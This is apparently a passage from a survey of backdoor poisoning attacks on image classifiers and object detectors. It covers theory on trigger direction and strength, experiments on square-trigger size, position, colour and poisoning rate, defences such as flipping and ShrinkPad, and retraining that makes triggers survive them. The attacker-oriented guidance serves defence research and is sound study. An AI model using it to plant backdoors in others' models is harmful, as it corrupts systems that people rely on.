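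A higher $h_\mu$ improves accuracy only because the training set is finite. With unlimited data, raising $h_\mu$ would increase the gap between the classes and the spread of the scores in the same proportion, so accuracy wouldn't change. With limited data, the weights also contain random error, which matters less when $h_\mu$ is larger. For a classifier trained on about 9,600 CIFAR-10 pictures (3,072 numbers each), Flynn and colleagues estimated that this error accounted for about a fifth of the variance in the scores.

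### A corner patch in a real network

Flynn and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears outside linear models by training ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They poisoned aeroplane pictures at $\phi=0.05$, adding a 2 by 2 trigger patch to the pixel values in the top-left corner, in all three colour channels. They trained with 20 trigger strengths from 0 to 1.5, always tested at 0.5, and averaged the results over 25 runs.

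On this scale, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the strength is the length of the added vector, which is spread over 12 numbers (four pixels in three colours). A strength of 0.5 therefore raises each number by about 37 on the 0 to 255 scale used in image files, and a strength of 1.5 raises it by about 110.

As the trigger strength used in training increased, clean accuracy rose, while attack success rose to a peak and then fell, even though the test trigger stayed the same. In another set of runs, Flynn and colleagues replaced the patch with 20 eigenvectors of the clean data, keeping the strength at 0.5 in both training and testing. The attack worked best in directions of low variance.

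This is good evidence that the linear account captures something real, but it comes from one network and one pair of classes. The theory covers only linear models trained on Gaussian data with two classes, and the exact formula for $h$ holds only for the squared loss. For other common losses, such as the logistic loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that alignment peaks at a finite strength but have no equally simple formula for it. They leave models that learn their own features to future work.

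The theory also assumes that the trigger adds the same vector to every picture, but the change made by opaque white tape depends on what it covers. On a white background, for instance, the tape adds nothing.

### Keeping triggered pictures away from clean ones

Wang, Kundu and colleagues had earlier reached the same conclusion about direction, without assuming a linear classifier, in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023). They call an attack successful if, as the training data grows, the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs shrinks at least as fast as an unpoisoned model's error on clean inputs. They found that success depends on how well the trigger separates triggered pictures from clean ones.

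Let $\rho$ be the poisoning rate and $r$ the model's error on the poisoned mixture it was trained on. Let $q$ be the chance that a clean picture lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length away from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction. If the trigger is long enough compared with its overlap with the class difference, then

$$\text{error on triggered pictures}\;\le\;\frac{r}{\rho}+K\left(\frac{q}{\rho}\right)^{a}$$

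where $K$ and $a$ depend on the loss. The bound for clean pictures is the same with $1-\rho$ in place of $\rho$. When $q$ is small, few clean pictures are found where the triggered ones are, so a flexible model can give the two groups different answers without a conflict. The attacker can reduce $q$ by making the trigger stronger or by choosing a direction in which clean pictures vary less. A low poisoning rate makes the bound on triggered pictures worse, because both terms are divided by $\rho$.

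For Gaussian data, Wang and colleagues prove that the best direction is again the one with the least variance. With a fixed poisoning rate, the trigger's length has to grow in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Going from ten thousand examples to a million raises the required length by only about 22 percent.

If clean pictures don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size along it will work, given enough data. The single bright pixel in BadNets comes close to this case, since it sits in a corner that is always dark in clean digit images. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, show why such a trigger does no harm to clean accuracy in a linear model. If clean inputs have no component in a direction, the weight on that direction is multiplied by zero, so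 it doesn't affect clean predictions. They also prove that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor, but that example may have to be extreme, and they did not study whether a filter for unusual data would catch it.

Wang and colleagues tested their theory on two-dimensional data with a variance of 3 along one axis and 0.5 along the other. Errors on triggered points were lowest when the trigger pointed along the axis with less variance. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variance, though, because the two classes were separated along the other axis. The best trigger was therefore also at right angles to the class difference, which could explain some of the result.

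They also put a square in the bottom-right corner of CIFAR-10 pictures. Raising its pixel value from 15 to 30, out of 255, increased the attack success rate from 87 to 99 percent, and clean accuracy rose from 90 to 93 percent.

This is compatible with Flynn and colleagues' finding that attack success eventually falls as the trigger gets stronger, because Wang and colleagues used the same trigger in training and testing. If we do the same in the worked example by setting $\alpha_{\text{test}}=\alpha$, the average score of a triggered test picture rises from $-0.38$ at a strength of 1 to $0.27$ at 4.5 and $0.93$ at 20, so the attack keeps improving. A very strong training trigger reduces attack success only if the test trigger is weaker.

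### Models that learn their own features

A linear model can only add up pixel values with fixed weights, while a neural network can develop a feature that responds to the trigger. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, study the smallest model that can do this, which is a linear classifier with one extra unit that squares its input:

$$f(x)=w^\top x+\tfrac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2+c$$

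Here $u$ is the direction the extra unit responds to, and $\beta$ is the weight on its output. The data are again two Gaussian classes, and the trigger has the same strength in training and testing.

Without poisoned data, training sets $\beta$ to zero, so the extra unit does nothing. When the attacker poisons a share $\pi$ of one class, $\beta$ grows in proportion to $\pi\alpha^2$. On a triggered picture, the squared term also grows with $\alpha^2$, so the unit's total effect on the score is proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$. In a linear model, the trigger's effect is proportional only to $\pi\alpha^2$.

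The trigger strength needed for a given success rate is therefore proportional to $\pi^{-1/2}$ in the linear model and to $\pi^{-1/4}$ in the model with the extra unit. An attacker who uses a hundredth as many poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times stronger in the linear model, but only about three times stronger in the model with the extra unit. In both models, the loss of clean accuracy is proportional to $\pi^2$, which is negligible when $\pi$ is small.

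This gap can be large. For a task based on the digits 3 and 8 with $\pi=0.01$ and $\alpha=1$, Seddik and Seddik report an attack success rate of 97 percent with the extra unit and 15 percent without it. They assumed that $u$ already pointed in the ideal direction. When they trained $u$ as well, its overlap with the trigger reached between 60 and 95 percent of the maximum, so the assumption is only moderately optimistic.

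Their formula makes the required trigger strength proportional to $1/\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$, which equals the standard deviation of clean data along $v$ when $v$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. A trigger can therefore be weaker in a direction where clean data vary little, as in the other two analyses. They state the opposite in their text, and their experiments use the direction of highest variance, which by their formula requires the strongest trigger.

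### What the trigger looks like inside a vision transformer

The work on feature learning predicts that a network will develop an internal signal for the trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues looked for this signal in vision transformers. These models cut a picture into small squares and represent each as a vector called a token. The model makes its prediction from an extra token, the class token, which gathers information from the others.

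The researchers took pairs of pictures that were identical except for the trigger, and ran both through the model. At a given layer $l$, they averaged the difference between the two sets of internal values:

$$r^l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(x^l_{i,\text{triggered}}-x^l_{i,\text{clean}}\big)$$

This average may be the direction that represents the trigger inside the model. They tested whether the model uses it by adding it to the internal values of clean pictures and subtracting it from those of triggered ones, in 33 models whose backdoors worked at least 90 percent of the time. Adding the direction to all tokens made the models give the target label to 94 percent of clean pictures on average. Subtracting it restored the correct label for 54 percent of triggered pictures.

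They then removed the direction from the model's weights by replacing each relevant weight matrix $W$ with $W-\hat r\hat r^\top W$, so that those layers could no longer output anything along $\hat r$. The average attack success rate fell from 97.7 to 6.7 percent, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 82.0 percent. Only the attack that blended a pattern over the whole picture on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, still partly worked.

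For a BadNets patch on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, removing the direction cut the attack success rate from 79 percent to zero. The share of triggered pictures that the model labelled correctly rose from 19 to 81 percent, about the same as its accuracy on clean pictures. In this model, the backdoor depended on a single direction that had almost no other use.

Triggers that slightly change the whole image affect the class token in fairly early layers. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that this is because the model can detect such changes in each token separately. A fixed patch appears in only a few tokens, so the model has to detect it there first, and the signal reaches the class token later. In one of the smaller transformers they tested, changing the class token controlled a BadNets backdoor only in the last few layers.

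These results make the linear theory more plausible for real networks, although the direction here is in the model's internal values, while $v$ in the theory is a pattern of pixels. Wang and colleagues' analysis allows for this, since the input in their theorems can be the output of a network's feature-extraction layers. Once a network has learned to detect a patch, the patch could produce a very unusual pattern of features even if its pixels aren't especially unusual. Finding the direction also required knowing the trigger, which a defender normally doesn't know.

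### Which directions are good without a search

An attacker can use the theory to choose a pattern without optimising it against any model. They can find the directions of low variance from the covariance of a similar set of clean pictures alone. *Checkerboard* derives its pattern without measuring this covariance, from a general assumption about how neighbouring pixels relate in photographs.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so the rarest patterns are those that alternate from one pixel to the next. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) split pictures into gradual changes (low frequencies) and abrupt ones (high frequencies). Clean pictures consist mostly of gradual changes, while pictures with a pasted white square contain strong high-frequency components. On CIFAR-10, a detector that used frequencies caught 90.5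 percent of pictures with the BadNets square, compared with 1.4 percent for a detector that used the pixels directly.

A solid corner patch therefore has unusually abrupt edges but an ordinary interior, uniform like a patch of sky or wall. Suppose that each pixel has a variance of 1 and that any two pixels in a 2 by 2 block have a correlation of 0.9. The variance is $1+3\times0.9=3.7$ in the direction that brightens all four pixels equally, and $1-0.9=0.1$ in the direction that brightens two diagonally opposite pixels and darkens the other two. The variance is much larger for brightening an entire 32 by 32 picture, at about 206 if the average correlation between pixels is 0.2.

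By this measure, the solid patch is a much better trigger than a change in overall brightness but far from the best available. The calculation somewhat understates how good a trigger the patch is because it ignores the surrounding pixels. In a clean picture these usually match the corner, so a model can also detect the patch by the contrast at its edges. $g_{vv}$ takes this contrast into account. Still, Wang and colleagues found a similar ranking on CIFAR-10. Three more elaborate attacks, including one that slightly warps the picture, made larger relative changes than the BadNets patch in the dimensions where the data vary least.

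How much an optimised trigger improves on a simple one also depends on the dataset. The corner of a digit image is dark, so one bright pixel stands out there, and a search could hardly find a better trigger. In photographs, the corner may contain sky, road or leaves, so a simple patch doesn't have this advantage.

A white square changes the image in a less effective direction than an optimised pattern does, but it can compensate with a larger change. On a mid-grey background, an opaque white 3 by 3 square changes 27 numbers by 0.5 each, which gives a vector of length 2.6, five times the strength of the test trigger in the ResNet-18 experiment. Optimising the pattern should therefore help most when the trigger has to be faint, as it was in the *TrojanZoo* comparison, and much less when the attacker can use opaque tape.

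## Size, position and colour tested across 11,120 models

The theory above favours triggers that are strong and unlike anything in clean pictures, but it doesn't specify how large a white square must be or where to put it. Abad and colleagues studied this in the broadest controlled test of hand-chosen triggers, training thousands of classifiers on pictures with plain square triggers.

### The design

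The researchers used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 colour photographs in 200 classes. They enlarged the MNIST pictures to 64 pixels wide, the CIFAR-10 pictures to 128 and the TinyImageNet pictures to 224, and trained the networks AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

The square's side was 4, 6 or 8 percent of the picture's width, so even the largest square covered only 0.64 percent of the picture. It was white, black or a muted green picked at random, and sat in one of the four corners or in the middle. The poisoning rate was 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 percent, with dirty labels. Abad and colleagues trained every combination five times:

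$$\underbrace{3}_{\text{datasets}}\times\underbrace{4}_{\text{networks}}\times\underbrace{3}_{\text{sizes}}\times\underbrace{5}_{\text{positions}}\times\underbrace{3}_{\text{colours}}\times\underbrace{4}_{\text{rates}}\times\underbrace{5}_{\text{repeats}}=10{,}800$$

Another 320 models had triggers that subtly alter the whole picture, bringing the total to 11,120. This total seems to include MNIST models with green squares, although the paper says elsewhere that green was tested only on the two colour datasets. Without the green-square MNIST models, the total would be 9,920.

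The attacker in this study can only change training data. The victim uses transfer learning, retraining only a small part of a network already trained on ImageNet, a very large photo collection. For VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet, the victim retrains the last layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the outputs of the network's filters, and keeps the rest frozen.

The backdoors usually lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. The largest drop was for ResNet on TinyImageNet, from 84.0 to 81.9 percent at the highest poisoning rate.

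### Size and poisoning rate

A slightly larger square often turned a failed attack into a successful one. With a black square in the bottom-right corner of CIFAR-10 pictures and a poisoning rate of 1 percent, ResNet's attack success rate rose from 40 to over 90 percent when the square's side grew from 6 to 8 percent of the picture's width. A similar change raised GoogLeNet's rate from about 10 to over 80 percent. The baseline for ten classes is about 10 percent, so GoogLeNet had learned nothing from the smaller square.

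Raising the poisoning rate also helped, but mainly with small squares; with large ones it made almost no difference. Abad and colleagues conclude that trigger size contributes more to success than the poisoning rate. The comparison is reasonably fair, because the square's area and the poisoning rate both varied by a factor of four, but it doesn't cover much higher rates, such as the 10 percent or more in BadNets.

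The squares also worked better than the two whole-picture triggers. At a poisoning rate of 2 percent, the best attack success rates were 99 percent for a square and 90 and 59 percent for the whole-picture triggers. At 0.5 percent, the whole-picture triggers reached at most 50 and 12 percent. The whole-picture triggers are harder for a person to see, but a plain square works better for an attacker who can tamper with only a few pictures.

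### Position and colour

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the choice of corner for the square made no noticeable difference. Small black or white squares in the middle mostly failed, with success rates of around 10 percent. Abad and colleagues point out that on MNIST a square in the middle overlaps the digit. At a size of 8 percent, the position hardly mattered.

The results on TinyImageNet were the opposite. Corner squares mostly had success rates near zero, and one of the better ones, a large green square, reached only about 40 percent. Squares in the middle worked, and green ones worked best.

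Colour mattered most where it determined the contrast with the background. White squares worked in the corners of MNIST pictures, but black squares had low success rates there because those corners are already black. In the linear theory, a black square in one of these corners has a trigger strength of zero.

The other colour effects are harder to explain. On CIFAR-10, switching a small corner square from black to white raised GoogLeNet's attack success rate from 10 to almost 90 percent at the lowest poisoning rate. Small squares in the middle generally needed to be green. No colour or position was best everywhere, so an attacker who doesn't know the victim's model can't rely on a single best choice. The attacker could instead use a surrogate model's gradients to search for a good location.

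Abad and colleagues suggest that position matters differently on TinyImageNet because its objects are often off-centre, unlike those in MNIST and CIFAR-10. This might explain why a square in the middle does no harm there, but not why a square in the corner fails. They also suggest that convolutional networks sometimes learn where a feature appears, even though their filters scan the whole picture. Both ideas are conjectures, since no experiment in the study isolates either. The explanation for black squares on black backgrounds is much more certain.

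### Why AlexNet resisted

AlexNet was the hardest network to backdoor. When Abad and colleagues retrained only its last layer, the attack success rate was close to zero. They then unfroze the network step by step, and it began to learn the backdoor once all three fully connected layers could change. They used that setup for the main experiments, but most attacks on AlexNet still did poorly unless the square was large.

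Abad and colleagues attribute VGG's vulnerability to its size, arguing that a network with more neurons can memorise more patterns from a few examples. But most of VGG's weights were frozen, while AlexNet had three full layers to train and still resisted the backdoor. They accept that size can't fully explain AlexNet's resistance, and suspect that dropout, which randomly switches off some units during training, contributes. In AlexNet, dropout acts directly on the output of the convolutional layers, so it may sometimes hide the trigger's signal, but they say this needs more experiments.

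Batch normalisation is another possible explanation, which they didn't test. In the other three networks, batch normalisation layers meant that training could still strengthen or weaken individual filters by changing how their outputs were rescaled. AlexNet has no such layers, so freezing its convolutional layers fixed their response to the trigger. A CIFAR-10 example is consistent with this. A square with a side of 8 percent changed the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer visibly more than a 4 percent square did, and only the larger one gave a high attack success rate.

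### How far freezing explains the failures

Abad and colleagues conclude that a backdoor is easier to plant when the victim trains a network from scratch. Their evidence is indirect, because they unfroze layers of AlexNet instead of training whole networks. On TinyImageNet, they also had to unfreeze some of AlexNet's convolutional layers, and the network's clean accuracy fell from about 46 to 22 percent.

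The conclusion is still plausible because the frozen layers extract features that were useful for recognising ImageNet photographs. If a small square barely changes those features, the last layer cannot learn to detect it. The BadNets digit classifier, by contrast, could develop filters that detected the trigger.

A patch trigger can still work when layers are frozen, though. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that works when the victim retrains only the last layer. On CIFAR-10, its patch measured 8 by 8 pixels, a quarter of the picture's width and about three times as wide as the largest square in Abad and colleagues' study. The attacker also optimised the poisoned pictures instead of just pasting the patch onto them.

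*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports a 100 percent attack success rate for whole networks trained on TinyImageNet with a white 6 by 6 pixel square in the bottom-right corner, so the corner position alone doesn't prevent the attack from working. But this square was a little larger than any in Abad and colleagues' study, at 9.4 percent of the image width, and the poisoning rate was 10 percent, five times their maximum.

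Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used much lower poisoning rates in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*. They trained a 34-layer ResNet for 100 passes through the data, with a BadNets patch on randomly chosen pictures. The attack success rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Approximate poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 62.6 | 4.9 |
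| 0.4% | 81.7 | 37.2 |
| 0.8% | 89.2 | 48.9 |

At 1 percent, the figure for TinyImageNet was 60.5 percent, far above the near-zero results for most of Abad and colleagues' corner squares. This suggests that freezing explains much of the squares' failure, although the two studies also used different networks and patches. The dataset also matters, because TinyImageNet was harder to poison than CIFAR-10 at every rate in the table. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports that networks couldn't learn several small, simple triggers on datasets much more complex than CIFAR-10, and it uses only a BadNets patch on TinyImageNet.

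Cropping could be a third cause. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) moved its patch towards the centre of 224-pixel photographs because standard ImageNet training might otherwise crop it out. One common procedure enlarges a picture to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224, which removes 6.25 percent from each side. This would delete a 4 or 6 percent corner square and leave only a small part of an 8 percent one. Abad and colleagues describe resizing their pictures but don't mention cropping, so there is no evidence that it happened in their experiments.

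None of these studies trained the same network on the same poisoned TinyImageNet images both with and without frozen layers, a comparison that would show how much freezing matters.

### Small triggers on chest radiographs

In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) tested how small a trigger can be in medical images, using a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs labelled for 14 diseases. They put black squares of 1 to 16 pixels on 40 percent of the training images and changed the labels to show only the target disease. They counted an attack as successful if the network gave the target disease a probability of at least 60 percent on a triggered image from a patient without it.

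They measured success after each pass through the training data and reported the best and worst results. In the best case, even a single black pixel worked every time. The control on clean data reached 57 percent by the same measure, so a high score is less impressive here than it would be with ten exclusive classes. In the worst case, the attack was much more reliable with squares of at least 3 by 3 pixels. The worst case matters because an attacker who only supplies data can't choose when the victim stops training.

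Nwadike and colleagues also compared a trigger fixed at the centre with one placed at random. The worst success rates were 99 percent for the fixed trigger and 96 percent for the random one. When they required a probability of 90 percent instead of 60, the worst rates fell to 67 percent for the fixed trigger, whose results varied widely between runs, and 90 percent for the random one. A network can therefore learn a small square without relying on its exact location if the training images show it in many places.

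The poisoning rate was 20 times the highest in Abad and colleagues' study, so the results don't show that one pixel is enough for an attacker with limited access. Better evidence comes from CIFAR-10, where *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) reports a 91 percent attack success rate for a one-pixel trigger at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent.

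### A red patch and a noise patch in a driving game

In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested small patches on a model that acts instead of classifying pictures. The model was trained by behavioural cloning, which means it learned to copy an expert's actions. The expert was another trained program playing a car-racing game. The model took pictures 96 pixels wide as input and chose one of five actions, such as steering left or pressing the gas.

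The attack used clean labels. The researchers put a 3 by 3 patch in the top-left corner of some pictures in which the expert pressed the gas, and left the recorded action unchanged. They used two kinds of patch, one plain red and the other random noise around a mid-grey. They generated the noise once and reused it, so both triggers were static.

With 5 percent of the gas pictures poisoned, or 2.3 percent of the whole dataset, the model pressed the gas on 96 percent of pictures with the red patch, 80 percent of those with the noise patch and 31 percent of those without a patch. Average scores in ordinary play were almost the same, at 839 for red, 837 for noise and 841 without poisoning. The noise patch needed a higher poisoning rate, about 20 to 25 percent of gas pictures, to come close to full control.

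Kalra and colleagues attribute the red patch's advantage to its strong contrast and uniform colour. But the red patch also changes the picture more than the noise does. On a mid-grey background, it changes each pixel by about 221 levels, measured as a distance across the three colour channels, while the noise typically changes it by about 52. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of its strength. It also doesn't show that plain patches beat optimised ones, because the noise was not optimised.

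The difference mattered when the attacker could show the trigger only 100 times per game. Kalra and colleagues showed it when the model was very confident in an action other than gas, for example in a sharp turn. With the red patch, the average score fell from 833 to about −4,700, though scores varied widely between games. With the noise patch, it fell from 858 to 577. Showing the red patch at random moments lowered the score only to 795.

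Kalra and colleagues also varied the patch's size and found that control stopped improving at about 5 by 5 pixels, or 5 percent of the width. They conclude that the share of poisoned pictures may matter more than patch size, the reverse of what Abad and colleagues found. The two results are compatible if size matters only until the patch is large enough for a network to detect reliably. Kalra and colleagues trained a small network on simple game graphics, and most of the sizes they tried were probably above that point. Abad and colleagues' squares were closer to it, because most of the layers in their networks couldn't adapt.

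### When a white square in the corner is enough

Many researchers assume that a small white square in a corner will work. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) uses a 3 by 3 white corner patch on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates of 5 to 50 percent. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) put the same square in the bottom-right corner at rates of 5 to 20 percent.

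These conditions are easy for the attacker. A 3 by 3 square takes up 9.4 percent of the width of a 32-pixel-wide picture, which is above the size at which position stopped mattering on CIFAR-10 in Abad and colleagues' study. The lowest poisoning rate here is also more than twice the highest in that study.

Even then, success isn't guaranteed. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, a 3 by 3 white square at a poisoning rate of 10 percent succeeded 95 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 59 percent on German road signs. In the *Neural Cleanse* experiments, a 4 by 4 square succeeded more than 97 percent of the time on German road signs, though with a different network.

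The poisoning rate an attacker needs is also hard to predict. At a poisoning rate of about 0.1 percent on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 1.7 percent for a BadNets patch, while *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* reports 99.9 percent. Differences in the patches or in training could explain the gap. The choice of patch can have a large effect in clean-label attacks, where the poisoned images keep their correct labels. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), replacing the patch in one clean-label attack with the patch from another attack cut its success rate from 86 to 2 percent.

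A white square in a fixed corner therefore usually works if it stands out from the background, isn't cropped away and is at least 8 percent as wide as the picture. This assumes that the victim trains most of the network on data in which a few percent of the pictures are poisoned. Smaller squares and lower poisoning rates sometimes work too, but an attacker who can't test the victim's model can't be sure they will. The results also assume that the square appears in the same place in training and testing, which an attacker using a real sticker can't guarantee.

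## Moving the square by three pixels: why fixed triggers fail in front of a camera

Small camera movements change which pixels a sticker covers. Suppose a camera has a 60-degree field of view and the software reduces its pictures to 32 pixels across, the size used in CIFAR-10. Turning the camera by about six degrees then shifts everything near the middle of the picture by three pixels. Doubling the distance to the object halves the sticker's width. Li and colleagues, who introduced this subject by defining a trigger's location and appearance, measured how changes of this size affect a backdoor.

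### Moving and dimming the trigger

VGG-19 and ResNet-34 were trained on CIFAR-10 with a 3 by 3 square of black and mid-grey pixels (values 0 and 128) in the bottom-right corner. The attack success rate was 100 percent when the square stayed there in the test pictures. Moving it by two or three pixels, with nothing else changed, reduced the rate to below 50 percent.

The networks had no training examples of such a shift to learn from. A quarter of the training pictures carried the trigger, and it always covered the same nine pixels. Li, Zhai and colleagues stamped the square on after the random cropping that adds variety to training pictures, as they explain in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020), a longer version of the study.

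A linear classifier would fail completely here, because it has a separate weight for each pixel and moving the square three pixels takes it off every pixel it covered in training. Convolutional networks should do better, since their filters scan the whole picture. Li and colleagues don't explain why the networks did so badly. One possible reason is that filters near the edge also cover the blank padding beyond it, so a network can learn to respond to a square only when it touches the corner.

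Li and colleagues also changed the square's grey value without moving it. The success rate fell sharply as the grey got darker but hardly changed as it got brighter. This fits the linear theory, in which a trigger's effect on the score grows with its strength at test time. Turner and colleagues saw the same effect with their faint added pattern. Wherever the faint pattern worked more than 20 percent of the time, showing it at full strength raised the success rate to nearly 100 percent.

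In these experiments, a moderate change in the brightness of the whole picture did less damage to the attack than a small shift in the trigger's position. With random brightness changes of up to 40 percent, the BadNets trigger still worked every time on ResNet-34. It also kept working under random noise strong enough to cut clean accuracy to 36 percent. The brightness result is consistent with the dimming test, because a 40 percent cut takes a grey of 128 down only to 77 and darkens the surroundings as well. However, a uniform brightness change is a poor imitation of glare or a shadow across a sticker.

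### Flipping and shrinking as a defence

If moving the trigger slightly disables it, a defender can do this without knowing what the trigger looks like. Li and colleagues tried two ways of altering each picture before the model classifies it. The first flips the picture left to right. The second, called ShrinkPad, shrinks the picture by a few pixels and adds a black border at random around it to restore the original size.

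The results for BadNets, in percent, were as follows.

| Change to the test picture | VGG-19 clean accuracy | VGG-19 attack success | ResNet-34 clean accuracy | ResNet-34 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 100 | 94.1 | 100 |
| Flip | 91.0 | 1.1 | 93.6 | 0.8 |
| Shrink by 1 pixel | 88.1 | 91.8 | 90.9 | 58.1 |
| Shrink by 2 pixels | 88.7 | 22.7 | 92.1 | 14.9 |
| Shrink by 3 pixels | 88.7 | 2.6 | 90.7 | 6.5 |
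| Shrink by 4 pixels | 87.6 | 1.6 | 91.4 | 1.5 |

A success rate of about 1 percent means the backdoor has stopped working. Li and colleagues left pictures of the target class out of the count. If a model mislabelled 9 percent of the remaining pictures, with its errors spread evenly over nine wrong labels, it would give the target label to 1 percent of them by accident.

Shrinking a 32-pixel picture by four pixels is enough to make a fixed trigger fail. The 28-pixel picture fits into the 32-pixel frame in 25 positions, and only one leaves the bottom-right corner where it was. Even in that position, resizing has blurred the square and reduced its width to about 2.6 pixels.

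The defence takes almost no time to run. On the same hardware, *Neural Cleanse* took about 30,000 seconds (more than eight hours) for VGG-19 and brought the attack success rate down to a similar 0.6 percent. But shrinking lowers clean accuracy, by about four points for VGG-19 at four pixels.

Flipping the image does not disable a symmetrical trigger. Turner and colleagues' four-corner pattern looks the same after a flip, and its success rate on VGG-19 stayed at 96 percent. Shrinking the image by four pixels reduced the rate to 4 percent.

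Optimising the pattern didn't solve the problem either. In one test, Li and colleagues replaced the square with a universal adversarial perturbation, a pattern computed to mislead an honestly trained model on many pictures at once. Like the square, it succeeded every time when there was no defence. After a four-pixel shrink, it succeeded 12 percent of the time on VGG-19 and 6 percent on ResNet-34, which was still very little, though more than the plain square. Optimisation did help the attacker against another defence, *Neural Cleanse*, which left the success rate at 100 percent.

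### Training on moved triggers

The attacker's answer is to apply the same random changes to the poisoned pictures during training. In the notation of the two-part loss, with $\lambda=1$, the objective becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}_{T}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x'_j)),\,y_t\big)\Big]$$

where $T$ is a randomly chosen transformation, such as a flip followed by a shrink of up to four pixels. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average loss over all the transformations the attacker allows. Computing it exactly would mean training on every possible version of every poisoned picture, so Li and colleagues draw one random transformation for each poisoned picture each time they use it. Over many passes through the data, the model meets the trigger in many places and slightly different sizes.

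Retraining restored the attack. The retrained version, BadNets+, had a success rate of 100 percent on both networks with no defence, after the image was flipped, and after it was shrunk by two or four pixels.

This test had a possible flaw because shrinking adds black borders. If only the poisoned training pictures had borders, the model could learn the border as a trigger and ignore the square. Li and colleagues therefore transformed the clean training pictures too when they measured the success rate under these defences.

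The attack tolerates changes to the trigger only within the range used in training. When the defender shrank pictures by more than the four pixels used in training, the success rate dropped sharply again. The attacker can train on a wider range, but this requires more poisoned pictures. Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack used fewer poisoned pictures, and training on transformed triggers lowered its success rate on undefended VGG-19 from 96 to 86 percent.

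Li and colleagues then printed some CIFAR-10 test pictures with the trigger in them and photographed the prints from near and far. The ResNet-34 model backdoored with BadNets+ classified every photograph as a deer, the target label, while the model backdoored with ordinary BadNets gave the labels of the original pictures. BadNets+ also worked on a few photographed images from outside CIFAR-10.

This is encouraging for the attacker, but the evidence is very limited. The study shows a handful of pictures and reports neither a count nor a success rate. The trigger was also part of a flat print, so the test provides little evidence about a sticker on a solid object photographed from the side or in poor light.

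### Why ordinary augmentation can remove a corner trigger

Random flips and crops, a normal part of training known as data augmentation, do not make every backdoor as robust as BadNets+. Turner and colleagues found that their clean-label attack, with a pattern in one corner of the image, became "essentially ineffective" when they trained on CIFAR-10 with random flips and two-pixel crops.

Cropping can cut the trigger off, whereas shrinking and padding the picture keeps all of it. Suppose cropping shifts a picture by up to two pixels left or right and up to two pixels up or down, with all shifts equally likely. A 3 by 3 pattern in the bottom-right corner stays whole only if neither shift pushes it outwards, which happens with probability $\tfrac{3}{5}\times\tfrac{3}{5}=36$ percent. Half of those pictures are mirrored, so the model receives the complete pattern on the correct side only 18 percent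 of the time.

The labels probably matter too, because a model can fit clean-label pictures without using the trigger. Li and colleagues used dirty labels and poisoned far more pictures, which gave their backdoor a better chance of surviving random changes.

Turner and colleagues' four-corner trigger avoids the loss, because a crop never removes all four copies. The one-corner and four-corner versions performed about equally well without augmentation, but augmentation made the four-corner version more effective. Turner and colleagues suspect that augmentation makes the objects harder to learn, so the model relies more on the trigger. They compared the two designs on a single target class, frogs, so the size of the effect may vary elsewhere.

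Repeating the pattern in all four corners of the image protects it from the victim's training software but makes a physical attack even harder, because all four marks would have to fall at the corners of the camera's frame.

### Triggers that grow and shrink with the object

Much of the recent work on moving triggers concerns object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a scene and label it. The same road sign may fill half the picture or only a few dozen pixels, so a trigger of fixed size is even less realistic for a detector than for a classifier.

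In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023) identify fixed trigger size as the main reason earlier attacks did poorly in the physical world. They scale the trigger's width and height to the box around the object, as Gu and colleagues did with road-sign stickers in 2017. During training, they also damage some of the trigger's pixels, choosing the damage that disrupts the backdoor most, and keep the attacker's label so that the detector learns to respond to the damaged trigger.

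In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) measured how much a fixed trigger size in training weakens an attack. They tested Align, an earlier attack that makes objects disappear from the detector's output and uses one trigger size in training. On the detector Faster R-CNN, its success rate was 62 percent with triggers of that size but 38 percent when the trigger was scaled to each object. On two other detectors, the success rate fell by 19 and 23 percentage points. When they trained the attack with triggers of random size, the gap nearly disappeared on all three detectors.

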